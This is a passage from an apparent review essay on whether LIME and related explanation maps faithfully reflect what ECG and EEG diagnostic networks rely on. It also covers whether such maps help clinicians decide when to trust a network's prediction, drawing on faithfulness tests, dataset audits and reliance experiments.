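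Neither account mentions a test of faithfulness, such as a deletion test, a measure of surrogate fit or a second run of LIME. They also don't give the number of maps the physicians reviewed or the share that failed to match. "Many cases" is hard to interpret without a comparison. Diagnoses of conduction faults and enlarged chambers depend heavily on the QRS complex, so a program that coloured every QRS complex without running the network would also have matched in many cases.

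The published examples show only the leads that LIME highlighted. When several leads carry the same evidence, LIME can give each of them a low weight, so a reader could easily conclude that the network ignored leads it actually used.

Two members of the UCSF team, Tison and Robert Avram, later worked on a larger project that was more careful about this. In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to recognise 77 conditions and applied both LIME and Grad-CAM. They say the maps gave "qualitative insight" but were not a full assessment of the dataset. Among the recordings they checked, both networks tended to highlight known clinical markers, and Grad-CAM usually picked out more useful sections than LIME did.

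They also compared their networks with two rival models on the same ECGs and described the rivals' maps as diffuse or noisy. This is weak evidence against the rivals, because a faithful map should be diffuse for a network that measures the rhythm or uses the same sign in every beat.

One of their examples shows that a single convincing map does not guarantee that a network will perform as well on ECGs from other sources. For an acute heart attack, Grad-CAM clearly highlighted the raised ST segment, where a cardiologist would also look. Yet the first network's AUROC for heart attacks and poor blood supply as a group fell from 0.984 on the home hospital's ECGs to 0.867 on public datasets. Differences in labelling may explain some of the drop.

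### One LIME model for each diagnosis

In *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions*, Singstad and Muten (2025) trained a convolutional network on 81,327 ten-second ECGs from seven public databases to find out which of the twelve leads matter for each of 30 conditions. The network performed best when they reduced the recordings to 75 samples a second, reaching an average F1 score of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.83.

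For each condition, the researchers trained one LIME model on 1,000 ECGs with the condition and 1,000 without it. They applied that model to every ECG with the condition in a held-out tenth of the data, then added up the scores in each lead. Across the conditions, the six limb leads scored highest, especially lead II, while the six chest leads scored little or nothing.

This may not be LIME in the usual sense. Singstad and Muten describe the LIME model as trained to fit the ECGs to the network's outputs. Taken literally, that means one linear model for all patients, with a weight for each of the 9,000 voltages in a recording. It would be a poor global surrogate, because 9,000 weights would have to be fitted to 2,000 recordings, some of them repeats. The data contain only 218 ECGs labelled with complete left bundle branch block, so each would appear about five times among the 1,000 recordings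 with that label. The recordings also aren't aligned by heartbeat. The 300th sample could fall on a QRS complex in one patient and on flat baseline in another, so its weight would have no consistent meaning.

The study used a LIME module designed for recurrent networks. In the standard LIME package, that module fits a new surrogate around every recording it explains, and uses the supplied recordings only to estimate the typical range of each input value. If the study used it that way, each map is a local explanation after all, and the lead scores are totals of many local explanations. This reading seems more likely than the other, because the study presents the map of one patient with atrial fibrillation as a local explanation.

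The local reading also has problems. The module alters individual voltages, which produces signals closer to noise than to an ECG, and single samples were too small a unit in most of the earlier tests. Among the limb leads, lead II is always the sum of leads I and III, so changing only one of the three creates a recording that no set of electrodes could produce. The paper also doesn't report how many altered signals LIME used.

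Adding up thousands of such maps would reduce random error but not these faults. Singstad and Muten acknowledge that the module was not meant for convolutional networks and that LIME may be too generic for waveforms.

Their result is also surprising because chest leads such as V1 are central to diagnosing bundle branch block. They suggest that rhythm disorders dominate the data and are easier to see in the limb leads, and that lead II has less noise. Both ideas are reasonable, but they did not test either. Replacing all six chest leads and recalculating the F1 score for each condition would have shown directly whether the network needed them.

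### A deletion test on EEG networks

EEG studies rarely test LIME, but Ma and Wang (2026) did in *EEG-Xplain*. They applied LIME and five other explanation methods to EEG foundation models, which are large networks trained on unlabelled recordings and then adapted to tasks such as detecting depression or recognising abnormal EEGs. They masked the parts of the input that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell.

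Across five models, the rank correlation between LIME's scores and the measured falls in confidence ranged from −0.3 to 0.8. Each correlation was based on very few patches of signal, so chance could account for much of the range. With five patches, for example, random rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5. Still, a good result on one EEG model does not justify assuming that LIME will work on another.

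Ma and Wang also pass the scores to a large language model, which uses its medical knowledge to write a report for clinicians. This could make the explanation less reliable as evidence, because the model can use known links between brain rhythms and depression to write a convincing account of almost any set of highlighted electrodes. The report would then be more plausible than the map but no more faithful to the classifier.

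### From a plausible map to a sound network

Much of this literature relies on the same argument:

1. The map shows what the network relied on.
2. The map matches what an expert would look for.
3. Therefore the network relies on what an expert would look for, and its reasoning is sound.

Researchers usually check only the second step. *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* says that the highlighted features should ideally correlate with well-established ones, to help win clinicians' trust. *Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism* applies a relative of Grad-CAM to a network that scores sleep stages. Its team verified that the highlighted portions overlap with the characteristic waves human scorers use, which is a measure of plausibility, and concluded that the network had achieved explainability.

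The argument fails if its first step is false, and there is direct evidence from sound recordings that it can be false without anyone noticing. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) tested LIME-type explanations with adversarial examples, which are inputs that researchers alter slightly to change a classifier's output. The researchers therefore knew what had caused each new prediction. The explanations could not reliably locate the cause unless it was rather obvious, and people who judged explanations by whether they looked reasonable accepted ones that missed it. Surrogate fit did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Adversarial alterations are an extreme case, and an ECG network's ordinary mistakes may be easier to find.

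A plausible map is still some evidence that a network is sound, but how much depends on how often a faulty network would produce one too. Suppose an auditor is 80% confident that a network is sound, and that a sound network produces a plausible map 90% of the time. If a faulty network produces one 10% of the time, seeing a plausible map raises the auditor's confidence to 97%. If a faulty network produces one 70% of the time, perhaps because the method tends to highlight tall waves, confidence rises only to 84%. None of these studies estimates that rate. Researchers could estimate it by training networks with planted shortcuts and counting how many of their maps look plausible.

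When an explanation highlights different ECG features from those a textbook describes, either the network or the explanation could be at fault. *Exploring Interpretable AI Methods for ECG Data Classification* (2024) compares SHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME, and rates SHAP highest because it was better at highlighting crucial ECG features. This comparison counts a poor match against the explanation method, whereas the San Francisco team counted a match in the network's favour. Both conclusions are partly guesses unless someone tests the network separately.

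The choice of examples is another problem. *A deep hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-BiGRU architecture with explainability for mild cognitive impairment detection* reports LIME explanations for two "representative" EEG segments. They are numbered 3233 and 5936, so there were probably thousands to choose from. The network was 97% confident in both predictions, so readers can learn little from them about borderline predictions, for which a clinician would most want help.

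*Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* calls single-recording maps anecdotal and instead averages relevance over 600 ECGs: 200 with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 from healthy people. It finds that average relevance rises with the network's confidence, but this follows almost automatically from integrated gradients, one of its two methods, because the scores add up to the network's output minus a constant.

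A more informative finding is that visible P waves counted clearly against atrial fibrillation, as they should, because the condition abolishes them. A map that simply favoured tall spikes would not have produced this result, which also appeared in a second database. It is therefore better evidence than a few hand-picked maps would be that the network learned features similar to textbook knowledge.

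Even a faithful map that highlights the T wave doesn't show whether the network is using the wave's height, shape or timing. A cardiologist who expects the tall T wave of high potassium will approve of the map even if the network is measuring when the wave ends. To find out, a researcher could make the T wave taller in one copy of the ECG and shift it in time in another, then run the network on both.

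### Faults that explanations have exposed

Supporters of these methods can reply that explanations are most useful when they look wrong, because an auditor can then test the suspicion directly.

There is a documented ECG example, although it did not involve LIME. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, studied a network that classified single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. Their addition was to place two extra steps in front of the network $f$:

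$$f(x)=f\big(\mathcal{T}^{-1}(\mathcal{T}(x))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ converts the signal $x$ into its component frequencies and $\mathcal{T}^{-1}$ converts it back. The two steps cancel out, so the network makes the same predictions without retraining, and researchers can calculate relevance for each frequency as well as each moment in time.

The frequency map showed that the classifier relied on the signal's mean, which is not a sensible basis for a diagnosis. The ordinary map over time did not show this, because every sample contributes equally to the mean and no moment stands out. Vielhaben and colleagues show the same difference with a network that identifies a speaker's sex. Relevance was spread across the loud parts of the recording in the map over time, but the frequency map concentrated it between 180 and 200 cycles per second, a pitch typical of female voices, and at multiples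 of that pitch.

LIME could use the same idea by masking frequency bands, or the mean, instead of stretches of time. Mains hum would then be a single part with a large weight, rather than a faint influence on every window. But someone would have to think of trying those parts, and time windows that all look normal would give them no reason to.

Some faults are easier to find without an explanation map. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues cleaned the ECGs from other institutions by filtering out baseline drift, suppressing mains interference and rescaling the voltages. This raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.995 on ECGs from a Canadian study of ageing, and from 0.813 to 0.988 on ECGs from the UK Biobank. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three steps, but it shows that differences in equipment and recording could badly impair the networks' performance.

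### Auditing a whole dataset

Wagner and colleagues object that most ECG studies illustrate their claims with hand-picked examples. They propose testing the explanation method first, then averaging its maps over many patients, then testing directly whether the network uses particular medical criteria. They used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, and two convolutional networks, one small and one large.

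**Testing the method.** They trained versions of the networks to predict the height of the P wave, the R peak (the tall spike of the QRS complex) or the T wave in each lead. A network can hardly measure a T wave without looking at it, so a good map should highlight the T wave in the lead concerned. To score the choice of lead, they calculated

$$s_\ell=\frac{\lVert a_\ell\rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{12}\lVert a_i\rVert},$$

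where $a_i$ is the part of the map that covers lead $i$ and $\ell$ is the correct lead. A map spread evenly over all twelve leads would score 0.083, and a perfectly focused one would score 1.

Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all put the most relevance on the R peak, even when the network was measuring a different wave. Wagner and colleagues report that only plain saliency maps peaked at the right wave in all six experiments, although they write in a caption that every method favoured the QRS complex. They concede that a network might use the R peak to locate other waves in the beat, in which case some relevance there would be correct. Changing the height of the R peak and checking whether the predicted T-wave height changed would settle the question.

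They did not test LIME, but the same check would work well for it. If a method can't show that a network built to measure T waves relies on the T wave, it should not be used to look for anything subtler.

Wagner and colleagues aligned the beats and averaged saliency maps across patients, using the 100 most confident predictions for each diagnosis. The results agreed well with clinical rules. For past heart attacks, for instance, both networks they tested relied on the start of the QRS complex in the leads that cardiologists would check. For left bundle branch block, the maps centred on lead V1 but could not show whether the width of the QRS complex mattered. They acknowledge that the method also can't detect reliance on the spacing between beats, because it averages aligned beats.

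They also found a likely fault in the data. When they grouped the maps of patients labelled with one type of heart attack, one group contained a high proportion of women, and the smaller network tended to classify those ECGs as normal. The maps helped them decide which ECGs to check, but the evidence supporting the network came from a medical review of ten of the women's ECGs, which would count as normal variants by modern standards.

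**Testing medical criteria.** The last step uses concept activation vectors. To test whether a network uses "QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds", the researchers collect ECGs that meet the criterion and others that don't. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups using the activity $h$ in one of the network's layers. The direction that separates them, $v$, stands for the concept. The score is the share of ECGs with a given diagnosis for which moving the activity in that direction raises the network's output for the diagnosis:

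$$\text{score}=\frac{\#\{x:\nabla_h f(x)\cdot v>0\}}{\#\{x\}}.$$

Scores range from near 0, when the concept counts against the diagnosis, to near 1, when it counts towards it. Wagner and colleagues repeated this for ten directions in each of ten retrained networks, which guards against the differences between training runs that Arends and colleagues found in Utrecht. They accepted a result only if the linear classifier was more than 70% accurate and the scores were consistently above or consistently below 0.5.

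Both networks used the expected criterion for each disease. A QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds counted towards left bundle branch block. The maps could not provide this information about width. Abnormal Q waves, the dips at the start of the QRS complex, counted towards heart attack.

This is much better evidence than a few plausible maps, but it can still mislead. Many of the ECGs with a broad QRS complex come from patients with left bundle branch block. If those patients' recordings also shared a faint noise from one ward's machine, the direction for "broad QRS" could partly represent that noise. A network that relied only on the noise might then pass the test. Choosing broad complexes from patients with other conditions, or widening the complex artificially, would make this less likely.

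An auditor can also define a concept by a suspected fault, for example by collecting ECGs with and without mains hum. Wagner and colleagues tested age over 75 and female sex as concepts, but not a suspected fault. Both networks made some use of age and sex, which a map could not highlight because neither has a location on the trace.

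## What happens when clinicians and others see explanations

Even a faithful explanation map is of little use to clinicians unless it helps them decide when to believe the network's diagnosis, and only experiments with people can show whether it does.

### How to measure reliance

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. An experiment on trust therefore has to include wrong predictions and report separately how people responded to them.

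Asking people whether they like or trust an explanation does not replace observing how it affects their decisions. Clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice and still follow it, according to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a paper on sleep recordings.

Better accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose a diagnosis has two possible answers and the network is right in a share $q$ of cases. If clinicians end up agreeing with it in a share $a$ of the cases it gets right and a share $b$ of those it gets wrong, their accuracy is

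$$A = qa + (1-q)(1-b).$$

Suppose a map increases how often clinicians agree with the network by the same amount $\delta$, whether the network is right or wrong. Their accuracy changes by $\delta(2q-1)$. If the network is right 90% of the time and $\delta$ is 5 percentage points, accuracy rises by 4 points, although the clinicians catch fewer of the network's errors. The gap $a-b$, which measures how well they tell right predictions from wrong ones, doesn't change.

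In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

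### The LIME paper's experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments, two of them with the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. In the first experiment, participants chose between two classifiers. One had learned from the original posts, and the other from posts with many of the words that would not help on other texts removed. The first classifier scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

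The participants were crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. They compared the two classifiers' explanations for six posts, with up to six highlighted words in each. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME and the greedy word-removal method, with posts chosen either at random or to cover as many important words as possible. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and posts chosen for coverage.

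This is a success on a task where the accuracy figure would have led to the wrong choice. However, no group saw the posts without explanations. The greedy method also worked well, although in the earlier faithfulness test it had missed many of the words that decision trees used, so people may be able to spot a badly flawed text classifier even with a fairly rough explanation.

In the second experiment, people tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten participants each saw ten posts with ten highlighted words and marked the words they would remove. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each participant, and showed each new version to five more people. After a third round, the researchers had 250 classifiers. Each person spent only 3.6 minutes per round. Accuracy improved on the web pages, which participants never saw, so the improvement doesn't depend on anyone's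 opinion of the explanations.

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

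Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students' trust moved in the right direction, but without a good classifier for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the explanations made them better at judging classifiers or just more suspicious. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures again.

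These results apply only partly to signals. Snow is easy to recognise, and an email header is obviously irrelevant to religion, but a suspicious stretch of ECG baseline is much harder to spot.

Choosing which examples to show is also harder with ECGs than with text. The selection method needs parts that mean the same thing in every example, as words do, and fixed windows of an ECG don't meet that requirement. Ribeiro and colleagues left the same problem unsolved for images.

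The word-removal experiment is the best example for ECG developers to follow. A developer who suspects that the network relies on hum can filter it out, retrain the network and test it on another hospital's recordings.

### Three readers and 20 ECGs

Neves and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which people read ECGs with and without explanations. The readers were a cardiologist with more than 15 years of experience, a recent medical graduate with top marks in electrocardiography, and a geriatrics resident. Each classified the last heartbeat in 20 four-beat ECG strips. Five of these last beats were normal, and the other 15 were split evenly among three abnormal types.

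The readers gave a first answer from the plain strip. They then saw the coloured trace and could either confirm or change their answer:

| Reader | Before | After | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 70% | 65% | 1 |
| Graduate | 80% | 85% | 2 |
| Resident | 65% | 60% | 2 |

Of the 60 answers, the readers changed only five. One change corrected an error, two replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and two replaced one wrong answer with another. The three readers together got 43 answers right before seeing the explanations and 42 after. (The published count of four wrong answers that the graduate confirmed must be a mistake, because the graduate started with four errors and corrected one.)

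These numbers are far too small to show that explanations help or harm. Each case counts for five percentage points, so one changed answer accounts for each reader's entire gain or loss. Nobody read the strips a second time without a map, so we don't know how often readers would have changed their answers anyway. The readers also worked very differently, with the cardiologist spending about a minute on each strip and the graduate taking about two hours over the whole task and consulting textbooks.

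A more basic problem is that the study may not have tested trust. According to the description of the experiment, readers saw the coloured trace after their first answer and the correct diagnosis only after their final one. There is no mention of showing them the classifier's diagnosis. If they didn't see it, they had no advice to accept or reject, and the study tested whether the colours helped them read an ECG. The description also doesn't make clear whether LIME or one of the other methods produced the traces.

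All three readers rated the explanations 2 out of 5 for overall usefulness. Their scores for individual explanations, from 0 (detrimental) to 5, averaged 1.6 for the cardiologist, 1.4 for the resident and 3.1 for the graduate. The cardiologist said that doctors read ECGs by applying clear rules to much longer strips, usually with information about the patient. The graduate noticed that the colours often did not mark the features emphasised in textbooks, and worried that beginners might come to depend on the colours.

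Neves and colleagues suggest that the maps may show doctors something about how the classifier works without helping them with the diagnosis. They also speculate that the classifier may use signs that people can't normally see. Both are possible, but a cardiologist would find a map just as strange if it were unfaithful to the classifier.

### How clinicians rate ECG maps

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (2024), Riek, Gokhale and colleagues asked three clinicians to review saliency maps for 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The maps came from a network built to detect heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. The clinicians first judged each ECG without its map, then rated the map from −3 to +3. The average score was 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness.

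Their confidence in the network's predictions averaged 1.71, much higher than either rating of the maps. They may have based that confidence mainly on whether the network agreed with their own reading. An average rating also can't show whether they were more confident when the network was right.

The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads had obvious ST changes. A map that highlights the wrong leads would at best distract a clinician treating a patient with chest pain. Riek and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the network is designed to combine information across leads. A developer could test this by replacing leads I and aVL and rerunning the network.

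Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) got a more negative response in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* when they showed doctors Grad-CAM maps from a network that predicts a person's sex from an ECG. They concluded from the doctors' feedback that the maps gave no meaningful information and were not useful in the clinic. Doctors don't normally read sex from an ECG, so they had little to compare the maps with.

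People can also prefer a display that they can't use well. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) showed medical professionals two kinds of explanation, a coloured trace and a counterfactual. The counterfactual showed how the ECG would have to change for the network to call it normal, and appeared alongside an average example of the predicted arrhythmia. All five respondents preferred the coloured trace because it clearly marked the relevant parts of the signal.

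The survey asked five people which explanations they preferred and did not test their decisions. Their first impressions are a weak reason to give up counterfactuals, which Arends and colleagues, after finding attribution maps unreliable, name among the approaches that may give clinicians better insight. A counterfactual can show whether a T wave would have to become shorter or arrive earlier, and a coloured trace can't.

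The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* finds that clinicians often take reassurance from explanation maps but seldom change a patient's care because of them. This reassurance is harmful if the maps look just as convincing when the network is wrong.

### Decisions when the prediction is wrong

The best controlled evidence comes from other areas of medicine. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA*, which the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes, researchers tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Each then saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one, and about half also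 saw explanations that marked parts of the chest X-ray. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy as evidence against relying on explanations. But accuracy fell even further when the biased predictions came without explanations, so the predictions caused the fall. The explanations appeared to reduce it by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped slightly, but the trial rules out a large benefit.

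The first author, Sarah Jabbour, said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Understanding both seems at least as hard with an ECG.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study in which 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also had saliency maps. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were wrong. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which did best in the Utrecht deletion test on ECGs, so a good deletion score evidently doesn't guarantee that a map will help its reader much.

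Some results are more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Of these, 34 improved and 20 got worse. A gain of this size could also come from dermatologists agreeing with a good classifier more often, even when it was wrong.

The strongest favourable result comes from a radiology study by Senoner and others. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) report in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that radiologists in the study, who were looking for lung lesions, were 4.7 points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone. They also became more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. If this holds up elsewhere, saliency maps can support warranted trust, at least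 when a specialist can check the highlighted area by eye.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports results in the same direction. Its participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs, first alone and then with AI. Correct AI predictions raised their confidence by 0.296 without explanations and by 0.409 with them. Wrong predictions lowered it by 0.056 without explanations and by 0.154 with them. Explanations widened the gap between the effects of correct and wrong predictions from about 0.35 to 0.56, but the standard errors were large.

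The effect of explanations may depend on the user's experience, though the evidence conflicts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations made lay people follow the AI too readily, while experienced physicians resisted its errors better. The sleep paper cites another study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts showed no significant benefit. Beginners have more to gain from good advice and are less able to recognise bad advice, so a study's result could depend on how often its AI was wrong.

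Under-reliance may be a bigger problem than over-reliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. In that setting, a map that made clinicians trust all of the system's advice a little more could improve care even if the map were not faithful.

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) write in *From signal to bedside*, a letter about the Utrecht study, that the effect of ECG explanations on clinical decisions remains largely unexplored. They call for randomised studies that compare clinicians who see only the network's predictions with clinicians who also see explanations. These studies would measure accuracy, confidence and how often clinicians override errors.

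Such a study would need many wrong predictions. If a network is right 95% of the time, it will misread about five of every 100 randomly chosen ECGs. Detecting a rise in the override rate from 40% to 60% would take roughly 95 readings of wrong predictions in each group, and more if the same clinicians read many of them. The researchers would have to include extra errors on purpose, which could make the clinicians more suspicious than they would be in a clinic.

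A third group should see fake maps, such as ones that always colour the QRS complex. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations they saw were genuine or had no real content. If fake ECG maps improved decisions as much as LIME's did, the benefit could not come from the information LIME gives about the network.

### Trusting validation or a simpler model

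In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanations are unlikely to build trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing models thoroughly on data from the developers' own institution and from elsewhere, and warn against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

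Testing a network's accuracy has the advantage of measuring what patients care about. A clinician could learn much more from two accuracy figures for Beck and John's network than from a coloured trace. The network classified 98.3% of heartbeats correctly when they trained and validated it on the MIT-BIH database, but only 73.5% when they did so on a mixture that included a second database.

But developers can find a hidden fault with external data only if the data come from places without that fault, and they may not know which differences to look for. Clinicians also can't tell from an overall accuracy figure whether a particular prediction is wrong.

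Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would replace the network with a model people can understand directly. Rudin argues that explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% to distrust.

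That argument works well against a surrogate meant to stand in for the network, but it is weaker against a narrower explanation. For example, the statement that flattening a P wave lowers the network's output by 0.8 can be exactly true without describing the rest of the network.

Rudin also warns that an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different features. In her example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could predict the model's output fairly well and still be wrong about which features the model uses. Ordinary LIME is partly protected from this because it removes each window independently of the others, but B-LIME is not.

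Rudin illustrates another objection with two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. One explains why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, yet they look essentially the same. A coloured ECG trace could likewise highlight the QRS complex both for left bundle branch block and for a normal beat. Also showing the map for the second most likely diagnosis would reveal this with little extra work.

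Whether a simpler model could replace an ECG network probably depends on the diagnosis. Rudin finds that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements. The width of a QRS complex is a meaningful measurement, unlike a raw voltage, so a short list of rules might work well for bundle branch block. Such a model would probably be harder to build for a condition that leaves no sign cardiologists can recognise, because nobody knows what to measure.

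### Explanations as one check among several

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that there is no need to choose between validation and explanation. They assume thorough testing and prefer a simple model wherever possible, but argue that explanations could still help developers reject an implausible model before an expensive trial and help clinicians report problems afterwards. Clinicians already weigh test results that are uncertain and sometimes conflict, and Cinà and colleagues would treat an explanation as one more piece of information.

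Hatherley and colleagues go further and argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the network's reasoning. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not be their real ones. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

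A good test of an imperfect explanation is whether it helps people predict the network's output, and researchers could apply this test to LIME. They could show cardiologists a LIME map, ask what the network would do if the T wave were missing, and then run the network to check. Comparing LIME to a colleague is less convincing. A doctor can question a colleague further and usually knows something about that person's record, but following up on a LIME map requires running another test.

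A map is also useful as one check among several only if it adds information. A cardiologist who approves a map because it highlights a raised ST segment has usually seen that segment already. The twelve-lead maps that Dobiczek and colleagues tested would have added little, because they looked about equally sensible whether or not the network agreed with the experts.

Cinà and colleagues concede that the defence is weaker for images. If an explanation highlights a patient's blood glucose, a doctor knows what that number means. If it highlights a kidney in a scan, the doctor can't tell whether the AI has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Explanations that highlight parts of an ECG have the same weakness.

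Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage over-reliance and suggest ways to limit it, such as requiring clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* notes that such measures make a system less convenient. Even a 30-second delay could be hard to justify in an emergency department.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases, which Cinà and colleagues also want. They disagree mainly about whether to show a map to a clinician deciding about one patient.
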